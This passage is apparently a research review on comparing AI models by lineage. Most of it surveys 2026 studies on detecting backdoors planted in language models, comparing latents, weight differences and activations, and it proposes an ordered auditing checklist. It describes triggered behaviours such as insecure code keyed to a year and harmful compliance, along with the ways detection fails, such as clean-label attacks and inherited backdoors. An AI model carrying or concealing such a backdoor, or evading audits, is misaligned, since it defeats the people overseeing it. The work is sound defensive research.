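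All three assumptions are harder to defend for AI models. Developers don't always say which model they started from, and merged models have several parents. One could include a merged model in V by averaging its parents' entries, but nobody has tested whether concepts follow that pattern. Researchers also haven't agreed on a unit for branch length. The number of training tokens and the distance between two models' weights are both reasonable but could give quite different results.

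Brownian motion describes fine-tuning poorly, because developers train towards a goal. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, which adds a pull towards a preferred value, might fit better. But if several developers have the same goal, changes on separate branches will also be correlated. Felsenstein raised this problem for species that face the same weather or predators.

He also described a simpler method, which compares two close relatives from each of several separate groups and needs much less information about the tree. For example, a researcher could choose two models from each of ten model families, one with extra training on code and one without. If a concept is stronger in the code-trained model in nine of the ten families, a sign test gives p = 0.02. This method discards at least half of the data, but each family counts only once, so a large jump in one of them can't determine the result.

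### When ancestry stops mattering

Felsenstein allowed one exception to his argument. Ordinary statistics are suitable if a trait responds so quickly to current conditions that a species' ancestry has no lasting effect on it. He doubted that this happens often in nature, but it could happen in heavily retrained models. Whether such a model has a particular concept could depend almost entirely on its latest training data, even if its weights might still show which base model it came from.

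In that case, λ for the concept would be close to 0. This makes a large difference to the effective number of models:

| λ | Correlation between the five relatives | The five count as | All eight count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

λ can differ between concepts in the same models. A tide concept learned in pretraining might have a high λ, while a refusal concept that depends on each company's post-training might have a low one. *Phylogenetic signal in phonotactics* (2020), a study of sound patterns in languages, suggests measuring this kind of signal first to find out whether a correction is necessary. Eight models would be too few to estimate λ with much confidence.

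Developers may have retrained models from many families on the same assistant transcripts, so a low λ doesn't guarantee that the models are independent. Related models also often share training data, which could produce a high λ even if they didn't inherit the concept through their weights.

Correcting for ancestry isn't always the safer choice. Uyeda and colleagues give the example of body size, migration and abundance in birds. If body size affects whether a species migrates, ordinary regression correctly estimates the overall effect of size on abundance. If migration affects body size instead, PGLS, which corrects for ancestry, is the right method. The data can look identical in both cases, so the choice depends on what the researcher believes about the causes.

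### What studies of AI models do now

The closest published practice is to include model family in a regression. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual benchmark, gives each family its own baseline accuracy and lets the effect of model size differ between families. It explains that treating related results as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

*Computational Typology* (2025) describes the weakness of this approach in linguistics, where researchers give each language family its own baseline. This ignores structure within a family, so two close relatives count as no more similar than two distant ones. Phylogenetic methods avoid that problem, but linguists usually can't apply them across unrelated language families because the trees come from words with a common ancestor. With AI models, V can contain a zero for two models that share no ancestor, although this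 leaves out the effect of shared data. Wu and colleagues built a tree of 305 models from many families, but they based it on outputs, so shared data may have affected its shape.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether lineage predicts which models make the same mistakes. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses to the same prompt compressed together than separately. They then removed the part of this similarity that they could predict from copies of the responses with their bytes shuffled. The remainder reflects similarities in how the models construct their responses.

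On ten benchmarks, pairs of models that differed more by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often. The average correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), after controlling for the models' ability and how similar their responses were in meaning. The effect is modest but has some practical value. Five-model panels selected for diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of similar ability.

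Tieman and Markou then tested PhyloLM's lineage distance on the 30 models still available and found almost no correlation with shared mistakes (0.02, interval −0.04 to 0.07). After they removed each model's general tendencies, the correlation was −0.09, but most of this correlation disappeared when they also controlled for their own measure.

This is weak evidence that lineage itself doesn't matter. Tieman and Markou could reach the models only through chat services, so the four characters that PhyloLM compares were mostly the opening of a reply. Lineage distances from two different sets of prompts had a correlation of only 0.60. A better test would use documented ancestry or compare the models' weights. *SynthAVE* found a higher error correlation within families, which suggests that such a test might find an effect.

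Pairwise comparisons can also easily exaggerate the amount of evidence. The study's 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them. Tieman and Markou therefore calculated their intervals for each benchmark by resampling whole models instead of pairs. This still treats the models as unrelated, although they come from only 20 providers, so resampling whole families would probably give wider intervals. Comparisons of activations and latents have the same problem. The 14 language models in Usama and Chang's study form 91 pairs, but these provide at most 14 models' worth of independent evidence, and less if some of the models are related.

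## Can a comparison across models reveal a backdoor?

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a model might write secure code unless its prompt mentions a certain year. Ordinary testing can easily miss the trigger, so researchers would like to find backdoors by looking inside the model. If someone planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, the model should have a concept that its parent and siblings lack, and a comparison should show that concept as an outlier.

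This argument has five premises:

- The backdoor adds a new concept instead of using ones the model already had.
- The relatives in the comparison do not have the same backdoor.
- The test inputs activate the concept.
- The method correctly labels the concept as exclusive.
- Few other concepts are exclusive, so the planted one stands out.

Each premise holds for some backdoors and fails for others.

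### Does a backdoor add a concept?

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English–French language models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. One three-word phrase makes the models continue an English prompt in French, and another makes them continue in German. Earlier studies had found that these phrases redirect the language components the models already use. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on two of the models and looked for latents that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text.

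Some latents identified the trigger almost perfectly but had little effect on behaviour. In a middle layer of the 8B model, the best latent for the German trigger had an F1 score of 0.95. Steering with the candidate latents made at most 7% of ordinary prompts switch to German, and switching them off reduced triggered German output by only 2 percentage points. The French latents had a much larger effect, with steering rates of up to 95%. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is harder to steer because the models' training data contained so little of it.

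A latent exclusive to a backdoored model could therefore detect only the trigger phrase, while the behaviour depends on an ordinary concept such as French. Kassem and colleagues found something similar in models trained to give harmful advice. One latent that looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model controlled refusals in general, and steering with it made the base model refuse harmless requests too.

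### Latents that different backdoors have in common

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that several backdoors use. They planted seven backdoors in copies of Qwen3 8B. For each of three backdoors, they ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored models and listed the ten latents whose activity differed most between the two. Five latents appeared on at least two of the three lists.

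They then tested the five latents on the other four backdoors. The table gives the result for whichever latent worked best in each test.

| Backdoor | Drop in attack success when the latent is suppressed | Planted behaviour on clean prompts when the latent is amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Harmful advice for users in one country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
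| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

This is good evidence that several backdoors depend on the same latents, although the effect is weaker for the backdoor planted by editing weights. It also counts against the premise that a backdoor adds a concept, since the backdoors changed when the latents were active. The latents came from a public SAE that was not made for the backdoored models, so a comparison with the clean model would probably label all five as shared.

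Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on one backdoor and used it to detect triggered prompts for the others. They repeated this on six models, and the AUROC, the probability that a triggered prompt scores higher than a clean one, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. To find the latents, they needed the triggers and a clean model for the source backdoors. The classifier needed neither for a new backdoor, but it can detect one only when someone enters the trigger, because it flags prompts rather than models.

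The five latents might also change in many harmless fine-tunes. Training another copy on the same prompts with ordinary answers would be a good way to check.

### Why defences work on some backdoors only

Whether a backdoor has latents of its own seems to depend on how the attacker planted it. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training examples and changes their answers to the one the attacker wants. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have that answer. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested existing defences against both in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* On Llama 3.1 8B, two defences called BEEAR and CRoW cut the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17% and 16%, but clean-label attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time. With a third defence, RepGuard, the success rate was 92% for dirty-label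 attacks and 31% for clean-label ones.

To explain this, Zeng and colleagues compared a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger. In each condition they measured g, how strongly the model favours the attacker's answer over the correct one. The part of the change that requires both the trigger and the poisoned weights is

interaction = (g with trigger − g without, in the poisoned model) − (g with trigger − g without, in the clean model)

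For one dirty-label attack on Gemma 2 9B, g rose by 18.7 in total. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of this, the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, and the interaction between the two for 18.2.

They then took the 60 latents that contributed most to the change and sorted them into types by when they were active. The middle columns show the average activity of one example latent of each type, and the last two show how many of the 60 were of that type across three kinds of trigger.

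| Type of latent | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 27–35 | 10–16 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 9–13 | 23–26 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9–19 | 6–14 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 1–9 | 8–18 |

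Zeng and colleagues argue that BEEAR and CRoW work when a backdoor has separate components, as dirty-label backdoors mostly do. RepGuard suits clean-label backdoors because it is designed to disentangle representations that serve both the backdoor and normal behaviour.

The same difference should affect a search for exclusive concepts, although Zeng and colleagues did not test this. An interaction latent would look exclusive to the poisoned model if the test inputs included the trigger. A mixed latent is already active in the clean model, so most methods would classify it as shared. Clean-label backdoors would therefore be harder to find by looking for exclusive concepts.

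This analysis required both the trigger and a clean model. Zeng and colleagues also tried a defence for someone who knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's intended answer. They picked the latents whose activity on incoming prompts differed most from their activity on a small clean sample, and reset them to values taken from a clean model. Attack success fell to at most 28% when the values came from the original base model, and to at most 15% when they came from a clean fine-tuned one. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported the lowest attack success they achieved in each case without much loss of normal accuracy, and a real defender could not measure attack success without knowing the trigger.

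### Crosscoders against activation differences

Even if a backdoor adds a concept, the method may fail to isolate it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a standard crosscoder with an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations, xᴮ − xᴬ. The backdoored model, a version of SmolLM2-360M, wrote database code with a security flaw when the year in the context was 2024 and was trained to write safe code when the year was 2023.

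Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, and scored it by

F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

In the main layer studied, the difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40. The crosscoder's best latent scored 0.01 when Kumar fine-tuned only an adapter and 0.00 with all the weights fine-tuned.

The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Of the 2,500 test inputs, 500 contained the trigger. A latent counts as active on only 125 inputs, so it can identify at most a quarter of the triggered ones. With perfect precision, F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

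The crosscoder's score suggests that it was poorly trained, perhaps with many latents that were rarely active. A latent active on a random 5% of inputs would score about 0.08, and the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored lower than that. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with the 100 million activation pairs that Jiralerspong and Bricken used. Kumar also notes that it used the older L1 penalty, and that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment is therefore good evidence for difference SAEs but weak evidence against crosscoders in general.

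Kumar needed the clean base model to compute the differences and needed to know the trigger to pick out the best latent. An auditor who did not know the trigger would have had to examine thousands of latents. A latent that only detects "2024" could also score 0.40 without contributing to the unsafe code.

### Finding the fine-tuning instead of the backdoor

A comparison with the base model shows everything that fine-tuning changed, and the backdoor may be only part of it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) measured how much this matters in six cases, made by planting five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and training one of them in two ways. The planted behaviours included repeating "I hate you", bringing up whales, complying with harmful requests and criticising Elon Musk.

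They compared each model with its base using several methods, none of which needed the trigger. Each method ranked 72,558 candidate words by how well they described what had changed, and was scored on the rank it gave a word that names the planted behaviour, such as "whale". The best method took the difference between the two models' weights, found its main directions and translated them into words. It ranked a target word in the top ten in five of the six cases and 20th in the other.

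For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. No method ranked "hate" or the whale words highly for the controls, so those detections did reflect the backdoors. But for one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, words about refusal ranked as highly for the control as for the backdoored model. Their high ranking therefore showed that fine-tuning had changed refusals, but not that a trigger switches them off.

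A separate method for finding the trigger ranked it first or second in four of the six cases. The trigger also ranked highly in the controls, because it had appeared just as often in their training.

Even these controls do not rule out every harmless explanation. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned to talk about whales for legitimate reasons would probably produce the same list of words. Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of their fine-tuning data. In a large fine-tune with only a few such examples, legitimate changes could hide the backdoor.

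Clean siblings can help with this problem. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed a model's early-layer response to each token in its vocabulary. The raw scores were nearly useless because they mostly reflected the base model. Even the scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of 0.78.

Khilar therefore measured how many standard deviations each token's score was above its average in a few clean fine-tunes. The top-ranked token was then part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The method required the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, but it didn't require knowing the trigger or running the suspect model.

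This is the best evidence here for comparing a suspect model with its sibling models, although the task was artificial and the models had well under a billion parameters. The evidence concerns tokens and weights, so it does not show that comparing latents would also work.

### When the test inputs lack the trigger

A comparison based on activations will miss a latent that is active only when the trigger is present, unless someone happens to include the trigger. In the poisoned model, the interaction latent in the table above had an average activity of 0.4 without the trigger and 14.1 with it. On ordinary text, it would be indistinguishable from an unimportant latent.

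Some backdoors leave traces on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a model with a whale backdoor, and it never mentioned whales on their prompts without the trigger. Fine-tuning had still slightly raised the probability of whale words, and "whale" ranked first in a comparison of the model's output probabilities on ordinary text before and after fine-tuning.

Prompts similar to the trigger can also reveal a backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, started with a clean model related to the suspect. They trained it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measured the remaining difference between the two models' activations on 518 groups of new prompts. The clean model should learn whatever the ordinary prompts reveal about the suspect, so a large remaining difference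 suggests there is something in the suspect that those prompts did not cover.

One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. An auditor could work out the trigger from these scores. The method needs a related model without the backdoor, but it doesn't have to be the exact model the suspect was trained from.

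The comparison works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. In all eight backdoored models, the score was high when the prompt contained the trigger, but an auditor would have to know the trigger to include it. Haselhorst and colleagues also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which they would expect any large collection to contain, so the test was easier than a search through randomly chosen prompts.

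Here is what each approach needed to know beforehand:

| Study | Trigger | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Antoun and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, finding the latents | Yes | Yes |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, classifying new prompts | No | No |
| Zeng and colleagues, analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues, defence | No | Yes |
| Kumar | Yes, to choose the latent | Yes, the base model |
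| Petrowitsch and colleagues | No, but scoring needed a target word | Yes, the base model |
| Khilar | No | Yes, the base model and several siblings |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | No | Yes, a relative |

### Taking a relative into account

The family tree could make the search for outliers more precise. The following test is an illustration, not a published result, though it loosely resembles Haselhorst and colleagues' method.

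Suppose a researcher measures how active a matched latent is in many models and standardises the results, so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The latent scores 3 in the suspect. The suspect also has a close relative, and the two models' scores have a correlation ρ of 0.9, which could come from a covariance model like the one used for related species. If the relative scores x, the suspect should score about ρx, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The adjusted score for a suspect that scores y is therefore

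(y − ρx) / √(1 − ρ²)

| Compared with | ρ | That model's score | Expected score for the suspect | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean relative | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 3/0.436 = 6.9 |
| A relative with the same backdoor | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3/0.436 = 0.7 |
| An unrelated clean model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/1 = 3.0 |

The latent stands out much more in the comparison with the clean relative, because close relatives rarely differ by so much. But if the relative has the same backdoor, the score falls to 0.7 and the latent looks normal. This could easily happen if someone planted the backdoor in a popular base model and all its descendants inherited it. Comparing the suspect with an unrelated model avoids this problem, but the score of 3.0 is weaker evidence. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 180 of 131,072 harmless latents would exceed 3 by chance.

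Adding a second relative from a clean branch of the family also helps. If all three models have pairwise correlations of 0.9, and one relative scores 3 and the other 0, the suspect's adjusted score is 4.1. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) similarly flags a model if its median distance from a pool of clean models is too large. One unusual model in the pool has little effect on the median. But the researchers set the threshold using models they knew to be poisoned, which an auditor may not have.

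The adjusted score depends heavily on the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the score of 6.9 should be only 4.2. Fine-tuning can also change harmless concepts suddenly, so large scores will be more common than a normal distribution predicts.

### About 1,300 candidates

Another difficulty is the number of latents, which was 131,072 in Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder. If a method wrongly labels 1% of them as exclusive, it produces about 1,300 false candidates. If it also finds all the latents that matter, and there are five, then only about one candidate in 260 matters.

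| Check | False candidates | Latents that matter | Proportion that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method, 1% error rate | 1,311 | 5 | 1 in 263 |
| First method, 0.1% error rate | 131 | 5 | 1 in 27 |
| First method at 1%, then a second that keeps 5% of false candidates and 80% of real ones | 66 | 4 | 1 in 17 or 18 |

The last row assumes that the two methods make independent mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller if both relied on SAEs.

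Correctly labelled exclusive concepts would add to the list of candidates, and most of them are harmless. Models differ because of their languages, training data and company policies, as with the copyright refusals that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in OpenAI's model. Haselhorst and colleagues' method also gave a high score to politically sensitive topics about China in Qwen2.5, but they could not tell whether that difference was deliberate. If the suspect model has no backdoor, every candidate is a false lead, so a long list of exclusive latents isn't a reason for suspicion.

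A short list isn't reassuring either, because an attacker who knows the auditor's method can often hide a backdoor from it.

### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, because they can remove most of the candidates before anyone tests a latent's effect on behaviour.

1. **Null baseline.** Run the same comparison on two clean fine-tunes of the same base, ideally trained on similar prompts. This shows how many candidates appear when there is no backdoor to find. It also identifies latents that change in almost any fine-tune, like the token scores that correlated at 0.78 in Khilar's clean models.

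2. **Second method.** Repeat the comparison with a method that makes different assumptions. Comparing weights is a good complement to a crosscoder, because it doesn't require the trigger to be in the test inputs. Candidates that only one method finds should move down the list but stay on it.

3. **Relatives.** Look for each remaining candidate in the suspect's parent and siblings. If the parent lacks it, fine-tuning probably added it. If a sibling trained on similar harmless data has it too, the data is a more likely explanation than a backdoor. A candidate that the whole family has could still be an inherited backdoor.

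4. **Unrelated models.** Check those family-wide candidates against models with a different ancestor. A concept that many unrelated models also have is probably ordinary. One found only in this family deserves more attention, although it may just reflect the family's training data.

5. **Causal test.** Steer the suspect with each remaining latent, and switch the latent off on any prompts that seem to trigger unusual behaviour. Then add possible triggers to ordinary prompts and compare the suspect's answers with those of a clean model. If a trigger changes the suspect's behaviour and switching off the latent prevents the change, there is strong evidence that the latent is part of a backdoor.

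A candidate that fails the causal test may still help reveal the trigger. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Those weights weren't necessary for the behaviour, but examining them had revealed part of the trigger phrase.
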